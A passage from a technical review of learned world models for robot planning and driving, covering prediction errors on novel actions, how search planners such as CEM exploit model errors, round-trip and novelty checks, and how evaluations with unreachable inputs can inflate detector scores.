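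Transformers trained to predict the next state in such an inverse world learned every transition in the training data but predicted fewer than 1% of unseen transitions correctly. Larger networks, larger worlds and longer training did not help. Across four types of network and four types of rule, 64% of the wrong predictions matched the state that a different action would have produced from the same starting state. A random wrong answer would match the result of any one other action about 0.1% of the time.

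This type of error is especially hard to catch with a detector that ignores the action, because the copied next state may be one that follows the current state in the log. Even if the detector scores the current and next states together, the pair could exactly match a logged one. Scoring the whole triple of state, action and next state could expose the error, because the log has no case of this action leading to that result.

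Detkov and Thomson measured only accuracy, so their study does not show whether the models were confident in these copies. The states they used are also arbitrary labels, with no information about distance or direction to help a network generalise. In a test with images from a simulated 3D environment, models trained the standard way predicted about half of the unseen transitions correctly.

### Failures that look like successes

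Robot logs often contain mostly successful attempts. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether world models can predict that a changed action will make a task fail. They introduced errors such as a weak grip or an early release into successful demonstrations, then ran the changed actions to see what happened.

On one group of simulated tasks, a released model gave 79% of the failed action sequences a predicted value above 0.5, which Xu and colleagues treat as a prediction of success. Failed and successful sequences had almost the same average value (0.601 and 0.603), and the AUROC for telling them apart was 0.497, no better than chance. This AUROC evaluates predictions of task failure rather than an out-of-distribution score, so a detector that checked whether actions were within the support of the training data might have flagged the same actions.

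In a test with a real robot arm picking up a cup, an automatic measure classified 65 of 71 model predictions for failed attempts as resembling success. The measure may overcount these errors. In a separate set of 15 failures, it classified 13 predictions as resembling success, while a majority of three human raters did so for only 8.

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *SCRATCHWORLD*, note that such errors can also stay hidden because most of a state usually stays the same after one action. A model can therefore have a small average error without predicting any effect of the action. In one example from a simple game, pressing an arrow key changes 6 of 496 variables, so copying the old state gets 98.8% of the variables right but misses everything the key press did.

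Lin and Zhang asked seven large language models to predict the results of actions in small programs written in Scratch, a visual programming language. When the models saw only the state, the best received 30.0% of the available credit for predicting changed variables in artificial test programs. With the program's code visible, the best score was 55.4%, so the models often failed to work out the result even when they had the rules. In a test about events, the models scored within 2.5 percentage points of the 50% they would have got by always predicting no event. The main scores measure prediction, not detection, so a missed event isn't evidence that an alarm failed. The models had not learned from a log of these programs, so gaps in such a log can't explain their errors.

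### Can training identify what an action does?

One proposed remedy is to train the model so that another network can recover the action from two successive latent states, which encourages those states to retain information about the action's effect. This doesn't help in the rail example, because that network can compute the action, −s/2, from the first position alone. It can do the same in a contrastive version, where it picks the real action from several alternatives. Neither version requires the transition model to respond correctly to a different action.

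The evidence is mixed, which is consistent with the benefit depending on the log. In Yu and colleagues' car test, action recovery with squared error helped slightly with two of the three scores, while the Gaussian version did worse than the ordinary model with all three. In Nam and colleagues' tests, the Sensorimotor World Model was much better than LeWorldModel at avoiding the block, but worse on the two tasks with new kinds of pushing. The two models also differ in other ways, such as how many past images they receive, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of action recovery.

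Detkov and Thomson found a more effective change for their artificial worlds. They gave the model a starting state and two actions but hid the state in between, so that it had to combine the actions' effects. Accuracy on unseen transitions rose to an average of 96% for three of the four rules. It remained at chance for the fourth, in which repeating an action several times leads back to the start. Accuracy also fell from 95% to 49% when the model had to infer one unseen transition before it could infer another. Training on sequences of four actions raised the 49% to 95%.

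This method would not help the robot on the rail. If the robot starts at s and drives halfway to the dock twice, it ends at s/4, and every value of c gives this correct prediction. Detkov and Thomson's models were trained on nearly all combinations of states and actions, so their data contained much more evidence about what each action does.

More varied actions provide that evidence directly. Suppose the controller on the rail adds to each action a random movement with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. A model with c = 0 now has a typical error of 0.1 metres on the log, and only c = 1 removes it. Even small variations are enough here because the true rule is linear.

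Xu and colleagues tested a similar idea by fine-tuning a released model on changed demonstrations, both failed and successful. On the first group of simulated tasks, the share of failures with a predicted value above 0.5 fell from 80% to between 30% and 43% across four training runs. In the run with the lowest share, the AUROC for telling success from failure rose from 0.495 to 0.743. The share of successful attempts that were predicted to fail also rose, from 31% to 38%.

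The type of variation also mattered. In a comparison with 140 failures of each kind, the gap between the average values of successes and failures was 0.124 with changed demonstrations, but only 0.014 with failures from the robot's own policy. A changed demonstration matches the successful one at first, so the model gets examples of two actions leading to different results from nearly the same situation. The two kinds of failure also differed in other ways, including their timing, so this may not fully explain the result.

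The improvement did not carry over to a group of longer tasks that had no changed demonstrations in the training data. AUROC on those tasks stayed at 0.49. Better predictions also did not clearly lead to better control. Average task success was 96.6% after fine-tuning on the changed demonstrations and 96.8% after fine-tuning on the original data alone.

Small variations in a robot's actions can't reveal effects that occur only after a larger change. If the rail has a buffer at position 2, a robot that always drives towards the dock with small random variations will almost never hit it. A model trained on this log may correctly learn c = 1, but it will predict that driving 1.5 metres from position 1 takes the robot to 2.5, through the buffer. A check on the predicted next state could catch this error, because no logged state is beyond the buffer. The check would miss an error where the predicted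 and actual positions are both common in the log, such as a prediction that a block stays still when the robot would push it ten centimetres.

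## Do the scores survive a planner that searches for good predictions?

In the tests so far, researchers mostly chose novel actions without looking at the model's predictions for them. A planner chooses actions by their predicted outcomes, so it ranks an action whose outcome the model overestimates as highly as one that really achieves that outcome.

### How the cross-entropy method finds model errors

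Many planners for latent world models use the cross-entropy method, or CEM. The goal is an image, and the cost of an action sequence is the distance between the latent state predicted at its end and the latent state of the goal image. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, a preprint from November, ran CEM as follows:

1. Draw 300 action sequences from a Gaussian distribution.
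2. Use the world model to predict where each sequence ends, and compute its cost.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost.
4. Fit a new Gaussian to these 30.
5. Repeat from step 1 for 30 rounds in total, then return the mean of the last Gaussian as the plan.

The predicted cost is the true cost plus an error, so a sequence can survive step 3 because it ends near the goal or because the model underestimates its cost. In early rounds, the sequences end in very different places, so true costs mostly determine the ranking. In later rounds, the survivors are more alike, so the errors matter more. Tian and colleagues measured this by running 50 candidates from a given round in a simulator. At round 10, the difference in true cost between two candidates was on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost. At round 20, it was only 44%.

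In *Search or Scoring?*, another November preprint, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a bound for a simpler planner that picks the candidate with the lowest predicted cost from N fixed candidates. If the prediction errors average zero, are independent of the true costs and have a scale of σ, the chosen candidate's true cost is on average at most 2σ√(2 log N) above that of the best candidate. This is 6.8σ for 300 candidates and 8.5σ for 9,000, the number that CEM scores in 30 rounds. Reducing the errors therefore helps much more than reducing the number of candidates. But CEM's candidates aren't fixed, because each round samples near sequences that earlier errors made look good, so Jia and colleagues treat the result as a prediction about CEM, not a guarantee.

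### Longer searches, worse plans

Tian and colleagues executed the plan after every round, always from the same starting state. Their main example is DINO-WM on Wall, where an agent must go through a door to reach a goal in another room. Success peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, while the true cost rose after round 11.

They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it reaches the goal but it doesn't, by analogy with images optimised to fool a classifier. To compute a planner's adversarial rate, they take the problems that the plan from at least one round solves and find the share that the final plan fails. The table also shows the results when they clipped every sampled action to the range of the training data. Cube is a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, and TwoRoom is another task with a door.

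| Task | World model | Success in the best round | Final success | Adversarial rate | Final success, clipped | Adversarial rate, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | 0.56 | 0.39 | 52% | 0.52 | 37% |
| Cube | LeWorldModel | 0.68 | 0.64 | 16% | 0.61 | 16% |
| TwoRoom | LeWorldModel | 0.80 | 0.77 | 7% | 0.70 | 1% |

Clipping helped on Wall but lowered success on the other two tasks. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were outside the range, so there was little to clip. The failing plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

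The adversarial rate overstates the harm done by a longer search, because it counts a problem as solved if any of 30 plans works. On Cube, the final plans failed on 25 of the 152 problems that some round had solved, but even the best single round solved only about 136. Part of the rate therefore reflects different rounds solving different problems. On Wall, the final plans solved about 25 fewer problems than those from round 11, so the longer search clearly did harm.

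Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven had adversarial rates between 14% and 68%. These seven include three world models and two planners, CEM and MPPI, both based on random sampling. The other six lost at most 8% of the problems they had solved, and DINO-WM lost none on Push-T or on PointMaze, where a ball must reach a goal in a maze.

The high adversarial rate on Wall comes mainly from faulty labels, not from a gap in the data. In the released training data, an action moves the agent twice as far in the images as in the stored positions. The model learned both, so it predicts only half the true change in position, and CEM exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. After Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5% and success rose from 0.39 to 0.82. A support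 score can't be expected to detect an error that the model learned from its training data. But the faulty labels can't explain the losses on Cube, or the 47% rate on Reacher, a robot-arm task, because those results come from a different model and different data.

### Scoring the finished plans

Tian and colleagues then tested whether any score could separate failing plans from working ones, using only problems that an earlier round had solved. The table gives the AUROC.

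| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the last predicted state to the nearest training state | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores on the prediction | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of planned actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

CEM moves every plan's predicted end towards the goal, which is an ordinary state, so failing and working plans look much the same in latent space. For all but one of the failing plans on Wall and 95% of those on Cube, the predicted end was as close to the training data as a real image would be.

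The 0.63 for novelty scores on Cube slightly overstates what a user would get, because it is the best of several scores and a user would not know in advance which one to pick. No score in the table measures how unusual an action is in a particular state, so the results don't rule out that a density over states and actions together would do better. In the rail example, such a score detected an action that was new at that position, even though the position and the action each appeared separately in the log.

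### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues' remedy, the round-trip check, uses a small inverse-dynamics network trained on logged data to estimate the action that led from one latent state to the next. During planning, the network estimates the action between two successive predicted states, and the check compares this estimate with the planned action.

In the rail example, the robot is at position 1 and the plan is to drive one metre away from the dock. A model that ignores the action predicts that the robot will move to 0.5. In the log, the action between those two positions was always −0.5, so the inverse network returns −0.5 instead of the planned 1. The mismatch shows that the prediction is wrong, even though 0.5 is an ordinary position.

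However, these world models predict only one state for each block of five actions. A robot that moves 0.2 metres five times ends in the same place as one that moves 1 metre and then waits for four steps. The states before and after a block don't show which actions the robot took, so a network trained on squared error to infer them returns an average. If it returns 0.2 for each action, the second block has a squared mismatch of 0.8² + 4 × 0.2² = 0.8, even if the predicted state is exactly right. The actions in both blocks sum to 1, so comparing sums gives no mismatch.

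More generally, the squared mismatch over a block of k actions splits into two parts:

‖g − a‖² = (1/k) ‖sum(g) − sum(a)‖² + ‖g′ − a′‖²

Here a is the planned block, g is the network's estimate, and a′ and g′ are what remains after subtracting each block's mean action. If the two states determine only the sum of the actions in a block, the last term penalises good plans as well as bad ones. Tian and colleagues drop this term. On TwoRoom, their network explained 96% of the variation in the sums on held-out data, while a network that estimated individual actions did no better than predicting the average.

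They add the mismatch to the cost:

new cost = ĉ + β [σ(ĉ) / σ(r)] r

where ĉ is the predicted cost, r is the average squared mismatch of the sums over the plan's blocks, and σ is the standard deviation over the candidates in one round. The ratio puts the two terms on a common scale, and they chose β on separate problems. Suppose the full weight on r is 0.5. A failing plan with a predicted cost of 0.1 and a mismatch of 0.5 then has a new cost of 0.35. A working plan with values of 0.2 and 0.1 has a new cost of 0.25, so it now ranks higher.

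The table shows the success of the final plan, without replanning, for the seven planners with high adversarial rates. JEPA-WM is a world model similar to DINO-WM.

| World model | Task | Planner | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 0.56 | 0.94 |
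| LeWorldModel | Cube | CEM | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | CEM | 0.37 | 0.41 |

The check adds 0.2% to 3.1% to planning time and leaves the world model unchanged. On Wall with DINO-WM, stopping CEM at its best round gives 0.56, and comparing individual actions instead of sums gives 0.64. Penalizing disagreement among five predictors gives 0.61, so ensemble disagreement is useful here too, although it requires much more computation.

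Replanning reduces the check's benefit because the agent can recover from a bad plan. With replanning, the check raised success from 0.70 to 0.81 on Cube, but only from 0.88 to 0.89 on Wall. The standard procedure for Wall stops each search after ten rounds, before the plans get worse.

The check can also reduce success where the planner was already sound. It brought no significant gain for the six planners with low adversarial rates, and success on Push-T with JEPA-WM fell from 0.67 to 0.52. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the adversarial rate first. Measuring it is easy in a simulator, but on a real robot someone would have to return everything to the same starting state before executing each plan.

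A planner can also search for plans that pass the check. When Tian and colleagues doubled the search to 60 rounds, success with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65 on Wall, with no similar drop on Cube. The lower figure is still far above the 0.28 for CEM alone, but the drop suggests that on Wall the planner can still exploit errors despite the check, only more slowly.

### Why a similar score detects nothing in MEND

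In *MEND*, a September 2026 preprint on detecting wrong predictions, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues tested an inverse-dynamics score on the same world model and task, DINO-WM on Wall. The score's AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance. They report that the network reconstructed actions accurately, so the problem with individual actions in a block probably doesn't explain this result.

The two studies apply the score to different predictions. Alrasheed and colleagues used predictions on held-out logged trajectories and labelled the half with the larger errors as wrong. Their explanation for the result is that the world model receives the action as an input, so even its wrong predictions usually fit the action.

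The earlier example of the rail with a buffer shows how this can happen. The model predicts that driving 1.5 metres from position 1 takes the robot to 2.5, through the buffer. An inverse network that has learned to subtract one position from the other returns 1.5, so the mismatch is zero even though the prediction is wrong.

Predictions that contradict their actions are probably much more common among CEM's candidates than in a log. CEM compares thousands of action sequences and can rank one very highly because its predicted states reach the goal, even if those states don't match its actions. Logging doesn't favour such predictions. The check is also easier than detection because it only has to rank candidates for the same problem, whereas a detector must compare predictions from many different states. Tian and colleagues don't claim that the mismatch can identify a failing plan by itself.

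The results are therefore compatible, although nobody has tested this explanation directly. One test would be to compute the AUROC of a single inverse network on both logged and optimised actions. The buffer also shows that the round-trip check can miss wrong predictions that fit the planned actions, which a planner can still exploit.

### A novelty penalty that improved planning

Jing and Boularias's *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, because it reports that a novelty score improves planning with DINO-WM. The score, described earlier, is an autoencoder's reconstruction error on the predicted states. At each round, CEM ranks sequences by

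cost = distance to goal + w × (sum of the reconstruction errors of all predicted states)

Jing and Boularias tested this on simulated grains, rope and cloth. They measured the Chamfer distance, which compares two sets of particles by the distance from each particle to the nearest particle in the other set. Lower values mean the material ended closer to the goal. The table shows how much each penalty weight changed this distance compared with planning without the penalty.

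| Material | w = 0.125 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.375 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grains | +8% | −7% | −6% | −1% |
| Rope | −27% | −18% | −16% | −7% |
| Cloth | −20% | −42% | −11% | −34% |

The improvements of 7%, 27% and 42% use the best penalty weight for each material. Averaged over the four weights, the improvements are 2%, 17% and 27%. Each figure is an average over only five scenes, so the gain for grains could easily be noise. Every weight helped for rope and cloth, which is better evidence that the penalty works.

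These findings don't conflict with the near-chance AUROCs. Jing and Boularias deliberately trained their world models on little data (only 100 runs of five frames for cloth), which makes the models more likely to predict strange states that an autoencoder can recognise. In Tian and colleagues' tests, by contrast, failing plans nearly always ended in realistic predicted states.

The two studies also use their scores at different times. Tian and colleagues scored plans that CEM had found without a novelty penalty, while Jing and Boularias included the penalty in every round. A score that can't distinguish good finished plans from bad ones may still steer the search away from bad regions early on. The ensemble penalty on Wall shows that a conventional uncertainty score can do this, but Tian and colleagues did not report a similar test of the novelty scores. They could settle the question by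 using one novelty score both during and after the search on the same model.

Boney and colleagues' denoising penalty, described earlier, was an early example of this approach. It also changed the search itself.

### Restricting plans to admissible actions

Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, a September preprint, propose a planner called LEAP. It has several parts:

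- A network trained on logged trajectories proposes an action sequence, and random changes to it provide up to 31 more starting points, depending on the task.
- A gradient-based optimiser improves each sequence by differentiating through the world model.
- The cost adds a second goal distance, measured between numerical state descriptions that a decoder computes from the last two predictions and the true description of the goal.
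- After the optimisation, LEAP clips the actions to the range that the environment allows, recomputes the costs and picks the cheapest sequence.

Pham and Bera show why this is needed with a Push-T example in which CEM's plan had a lower predicted cost than the expert's (4.40 versus 4.75), but its largest action was 2.32 times the expert's. With LeWorldModel and replanning, LEAP raised average success over four tasks from 77.5% to 94.8%, and success on Cube from 62% to 100%.

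Clipping probably explains little of the improvement on Cube, because Tian and colleagues found that clipping to the training range did not help there. In an ablation with fewer trials, CEM averaged 77.0%, LEAP without the second goal distance 91.0%, and full LEAP 96.5%. Most of the gain came from the new starting points, optimiser and clipping together, but the ablation does not separate their effects.

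The starting points may matter most. In these tests, the start and goal come from the same logged trajectory, 25 steps apart, so imitating logged actions already gives a reasonable plan. On Cube, LEAP optimises a single sequence for about ten iterations, so it has far less opportunity than CEM to find favourable errors. It also needs a numerical description of the goal, which CEM does not use and which may not be available on a real robot. Pham and Bera say that neither the clipping nor the extra term in the objective shows that a plan has support in the data.

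### How well does the predicted cost choose actions?

A planner can succeed often even if its cost ranks actions badly, so success rates are weak evidence about the cost itself. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, preprint, September 2026) measured the ranking by executing every candidate from CEM's last round in 144 episodes per task. The table shows the results for JEPA-WM. The small search scores 320 sequences in 5 rounds, and the large one scores 9,000 in 30 rounds.

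| Task | Search | At least one candidate succeeds | Lowest-cost candidate succeeds | Random candidate succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | Small | 90.3% | 56.2% | 34.0% |
| PointMaze | Large | 91.7% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Push-T | Small | 26.4% | 18.1% | 1.8% |
| Push-T | Large | 68.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Wall | Small | 36.1% | 29.9% | 3.9% |
| Wall | Large | 84.0% | 74.3% | 71.7% |

After the small search, choosing by predicted cost was clearly better than choosing at random, but on PointMaze it missed more than a third of the available successes. After the large search, it was hardly better than chance at choosing among the final candidates. By then, the cost had already guided CEM to a group of mostly good sequences, so it had little left to contribute.

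Zhang and Li found that the larger search helped on Wall, whereas Tian and colleagues found that a longer search did harm. But Zhang and Li compared only two sizes of search, so they would have missed a peak in between. They also used models from the JEPA-WM release, and Tian and colleagues found that JEPA-WM with CEM lost only 14% of its solved problems on Wall.

Zhang and Li tested whether the predictions or the distance measure caused the bad rankings by replacing each predicted state with the state that the agent actually reached. They measured the gap between the chosen candidate and the best one, on a scale where 0 is the best candidate and 1 is a random choice. After the small search, the replacement reduced this gap from 0.61 to 0.06 on PointMaze but only from 0.58 to 0.53 on Push-T. Better predictions would therefore fix most of the problem on PointMaze. On Push-T, the distance measure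 would often rank the wrong candidate first even with perfect predictions.

Jia and colleagues similarly distinguish search failures from scoring failures. In a search failure, a known solution has a lower predicted cost than anything CEM tried, so CEM would have chosen it if it had found it. All other failures are scoring failures. On held-out Push-T episodes, 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures were search failures, as were 19 of 25 on Wall. On MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the known solution never had a lower predicted cost than CEM's candidates. The cost separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when computed on real outcomes, but only 0.54 when computed on predictions.

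Tian and colleagues found that the failing plan had a lower predicted cost than an earlier working one in all 61 cases they could compare. The Wall result doesn't contradict this, because the two studies used different comparison plans. Jia and colleagues used a scripted route through the door, while Tian and colleagues used whatever working plan CEM had found earlier. The model can underestimate the cost of a failing plan and still give the scripted route an even lower cost.

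The size of the model's errors matters as well as the task. When Jia and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of the Push-T models, search failures became scoring failures, which a larger search is unlikely to fix. On MetaWorld, they found logged action sequences with similar starting and ending positions and executed the average of the nearest 30, without using the world model. This solved 127 of 168 new tasks, compared with at most 87 when the model chose among the logged sequences.

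Training a better cost function is another option, but Zhang and Li's attempt shows that it needs testing inside the planner. On PointMaze, they trained a network to estimate the number of steps between two states. When they used it to choose among fixed sets of candidates, the gap between the chosen candidate and the best one roughly halved. But when they used it to choose among CEM's final candidates, success fell from 33 to 28 of 48 episodes, and when they used it as CEM's cost function throughout the search, success fell to 21.

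## What do tests on unreachable inputs and predictions show?

In Tian and colleagues' tests, nearly all the failing plans ended in predicted states that looked ordinary. A detector that flags only impossible states would have accepted these plans. Such a detector can still get an excellent AUROC if the test contains enough impossible cases, so the AUROC means little unless the researchers describe the anomalies they used.

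The table separates three kinds of test case, with the corridor robot as the example.

| Test case | Example | Is there a true next state? | What a test can grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable query | The robot starts inside a brick wall | No | Support only |
| Reachable but unsupported query | The robot drives into the unexplored room next door | Yes | Support and prediction error |
| Unreachable predicted next state | The robot starts in the corridor, and the model predicts that it ends up inside the wall | Yes | Prediction error, and whether the predicted state is possible |

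An unreachable query has no true next state because the environment never produces the situation. If a model predicts that a robot inside a brick wall will move ten centimetres forward, the prediction is neither right nor wrong. So a test on such queries can check whether a detector flags them as unsupported, but not whether its score tracks the model's error.

Random noise easily creates such queries. For example, a small random change to every joint angle of a simulated robot can put its foot below the floor. This is another reason for caution about the noise-injected samples in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Alrasheed and colleagues leave noise-made anomalies out of their main results because their detector, MEND, learns by removing noise from states, so noisy states would be an unfairly easy test for it.

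### A grid with a wall in the centre

Suppose an agent moves on a three-by-three grid with a wall in the centre cell. It can stand in eight cells and has four actions, so there are 32 valid state-action pairs. An action that would take it into the wall or off the grid leaves it where it is. The log contains 20 of the pairs, and the other 12 are reachable but unsupported.

One detector scores impossible positions 1 and everything else 0. All 32 valid pairs score 0, so every comparison between an unseen pair and a seen one is a tie. Ties count as half, so the AUROC on the 12 unseen pairs is 0.5.

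Now add 48 impossible inputs to the anomalies by combining each of the 12 cells just outside the grid's edges with each of the four actions. These all score above the 20 seen pairs, and AUROC rises to

(48 × 1 + 12 × 0.5) / 60 = 0.9

The detector is the same as before, and it still can't recognise a single new pair that the agent could actually meet.

Adding impossible inputs can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a second detector catches 8 of the 12 unseen pairs and 36 of the 48 impossible inputs, with no false alarms. Its AUROC is 0.83 on the unseen pairs and 0.87 on the mixed set. It scores lower than the first detector on the mixed set, although only the second is useful to the agent.

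If each kind of anomaly is compared against the same normal cases, the AUROC for a mixed set is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by the number of anomalies of that kind. Readers can't work out the separate AUROCs from a paper that reports only the mixed one.

### Asking a simulator about invented states

Rollouts can also contain impossible states. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) measured errors even on these states by using a simulator to compute what would happen next.

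They first trained policies inside a learned model without any uncertainty penalty, so the policies could exploit the model's errors. Next, they selected some of the policies whose returns the model overestimated most and recorded their rollouts inside the model. They then loaded each imagined state and action into the physics simulator MuJoCo and compared the simulator's next state with the model's prediction.

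MuJoCo computes a next state for almost any set of numbers. It had trouble only with extremely large values, so Lu and colleagues clipped states to the range from −10 to 10. They acknowledge that the true environment might not allow some of the invented states. The simulator's output is the true next state if the invented state is possible, and otherwise only the result of applying its equations. Clipping a coordinate from 40 to 10 also means that the simulator and the model start from different states, unless the model predicts again from the clipped one.

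Lu and colleagues compared several uncertainty penalties with the true error. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means a penalty puts the errors in exactly the right order. The "other logs" columns use transitions collected by running different policies in the real environment, so all of those queries are reachable.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other logs | HalfCheetah, exploiting rollouts | Hopper, other logs | Hopper, exploiting rollouts |
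|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two networks | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted randomness | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The standard deviation in the first row combines the networks' disagreement with the randomness they predict. The first three penalties did about 0.2 worse on HalfCheetah when the policies exploited the model, but their results hardly changed on Hopper. Lu and colleagues conclude that detecting this type of error needs further work. They did not separate impossible states from possible ones, so their results don't show how much the impossible states contributed to the drop.

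They also tested whether the penalties detect errors or unfamiliar queries. In one test, the anomalies were the steps with errors above the 90th percentile. In the other, they were the steps whose state-action pairs were above the 90th percentile in distance from the log. The ensemble standard deviation had an AUROC of 0.90 for large errors and 0.79 for distance. One Hopper rollout included a wrong prediction close to the log and accurate predictions far from it.

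Even the higher figures leave many false alarms. In detecting the largest 1% of errors, the ensemble standard deviation had an AUROC of 0.93 but an average precision of 0.25. Average precision is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds that catch increasing shares of the anomalies, so about three in four alarms would be false at a typical threshold.

### Searching only valid inputs

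A test can avoid impossible queries by using only inputs that the environment accepts. In an August preprint, *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) search for valid starting conditions and actions on which a trained world model fails badly. An input is valid if the environment can run it through its ordinary reset or action controls and it passes a set of checks, though it may still be rare in practice.

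Their largest test used LeWorldModel on Push-T, with 12,016 valid combinations of settings such as the starting positions of the agent and the block. They ran each chosen combination with eight random seeds, averaged the four largest prediction errors, and subtracted a penalty if too little happened in the run.

Each search could try only 64 combinations of settings. The BasinLens method fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the error at untested inputs and the uncertainty of each estimate. BasinLens tries inputs where the error could be high, and also changes one setting at a time in the inputs with the highest error found so far.

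On Push-T, BasinLens found an input with a score of at least 1.60 in 35 of 64 searches, the Gaussian process alone in 26 of 64, and random choice in 7 of 64. The difference between the first two could be due to chance (p = 0.061). In four tests on Atari games, random choice or the Gaussian process alone did best, so BasinLens's extra step doesn't always help. The low figure for random choice on Push-T matters more for detection, because it suggests that a small random test set may contain none of a model's worst failures.

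The highest of many noisy measurements is usually partly luck, so Shi and colleagues retested the selected inputs with new seeds. In a smaller set of combinations, 24 selected inputs had an average error score of 1.31, modestly higher than the 1.19 for the default starting condition. Another test showed that failures can extend over a region. Inputs one step away from eight of the worst ones averaged 1.25, compared with 0.55 for inputs one step away from randomly chosen ones.

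LeWorldModel predicts latent states, and a second network, called a probe, estimates positions from them. A large measured error could therefore come from the probe. In TwoRooms, moving only the agent's starting point raised the error in its predicted position from 13 to 89 pixels. The probe's own error rose only from 1.1 to 1.7 pixels, so nearly all the increase came from the world model.

Shi and colleagues did not measure how far these inputs are from the training data, so some of the failures may be on inputs close to it. They also did not test a detector. But every input has a true outcome, so other researchers could use the failures to check whether a detector raises an alarm, though not to estimate how often failures occur, because the search is designed to select large errors.

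### Grading alternative actions by density

In the November preprint *Do Occupancy World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Bae and Kim (2026) measure how unfamiliar each test action is. They study models that divide the space around a car into small cubes and use a planned path to predict what each cube will contain over the next three seconds.

Bae and Kim describe a path by the car's position and heading at six moments, which gives 18 numbers. They put these on a common scale and calculate the path's average distance to the 30 nearest of 11,122 training paths. A path is "in-distribution" if this distance is at or below the 90th percentile for training paths, "tail" if it is between the 95th and 99th, and "out-of-distribution" if it is above the 99th. They changed the speed or curvature of recorded paths in 150 scenes to create 450 alternatives in each group.

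Nobody drove these alternative paths, so the targets have to come from the recordings. Bae and Kim recalculate the recorded future from where the car would have been. If a parked van was 20 metres ahead in the recording, and the alternative path leaves the car 5 metres further back, the target shows the van 25 metres ahead. This works for a parked van, but it ignores how other drivers might have reacted to the slower car.

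The table shows mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted and target cubes overlap for each type of object. A perfect prediction scores 100. ReCast, Bae and Kim's own model, uses the planned path to calculate where each part of the observed scene should appear.

| Method | In-distribution paths | Tail paths | Out-of-distribution paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOME | 23.2 | 11.8 | 7.9 |
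| COME | 31.8 | 21.3 | 16.0 |
| I²-World | 34.8 | 32.2 | 23.1 |
| ReCast | 37.8 | 34.6 | 31.1 |
| Shifting the last observed scene | 36.2 | 35.6 | 35.9 |

All four learned models did worse on rarer paths, which suggests that the distance score gives some information about error. I²-World outscored ReCast on the recorded paths, 39.7 to 37.4, so a standard test would not have revealed I²-World's weakness. Accuracy fell when Bae and Kim substituted another path from the same group and kept the target, so none of the learned models they examined ignored the path completely.

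The method in the last row needs no training. It moves the last observed scene to the car's new viewpoint, and it beats every learned model on out-of-distribution paths. The targets come from a similar geometric shift, so this test measures whether a method gets the geometry right more than how well it predicts traffic. The untrained method can't predict objects outside the area the car has observed.

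A path with few neighbours in the training data may also be one that no car could drive. Bae and Kim later checked whether a car could make the motion in each path, assuming exactly half a second between steps. Of the 450 in-distribution paths, 445 passed, but only 267 of the 450 out-of-distribution paths did. As many as 41% of the out-of-distribution paths may therefore be unreachable, rather than just poorly covered by the training data.

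They repeated the comparison on the 242 out-of-distribution paths that passed both this check and a check of the recalculated scenes. I²-World scored 26.0, ReCast 33.2 and the simple shift 40.7. The order stayed the same, but all three scores were higher. Impossible paths may have lowered the earlier scores, although the remaining paths also come from a different mix of scenes.

The groups depend on how researchers measure distance. With 5 neighbours instead of 30, about 78% of the paths would stay in the same group. The distance also doesn't account for the scene. A sharp left turn may be common in the training data but absent from motorway scenes, so an "in-distribution" path can still form an unsupported query when paired with a motorway scene.

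### MEND: impossible states and wrong outcomes

The third kind of test concerns the predicted next state. Alrasheed and colleagues distinguish two ways it can be wrong. The prediction is an unreachable state if no action could lead to it from the current state, and a wrong action outcome if a different action could have led to it but the chosen one could not.

If the agent is in the middle cell on the left of the grid and moves up, the correct prediction is the top-left corner. A position inside the wall is an unreachable state. So is the top-right corner, which is an ordinary position but too far away to reach in one step. The bottom-left corner is a wrong action outcome, because the agent would have reached it by moving down.

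MEND starts from Bayes' rule, which splits the probability of a predicted latent state ẑ into two useful factors:

p(ẑ | z, a) = p(ẑ | z) × p(a | z, ẑ) / p(a | z)

The first factor, p(ẑ | z), measures how plausible ẑ is as a successor of the current latent state z under any action. The second, p(a | z, ẑ), measures how likely the chosen action a is, given the change from z to ẑ.

Suppose that the agent in the log moved up from this cell half the time and down 30% of the time. For the action "up", the three predictions give:

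| Predicted state | p(ẑ \| z) | p(a \| z, ẑ) | p(ẑ \| z, a) |
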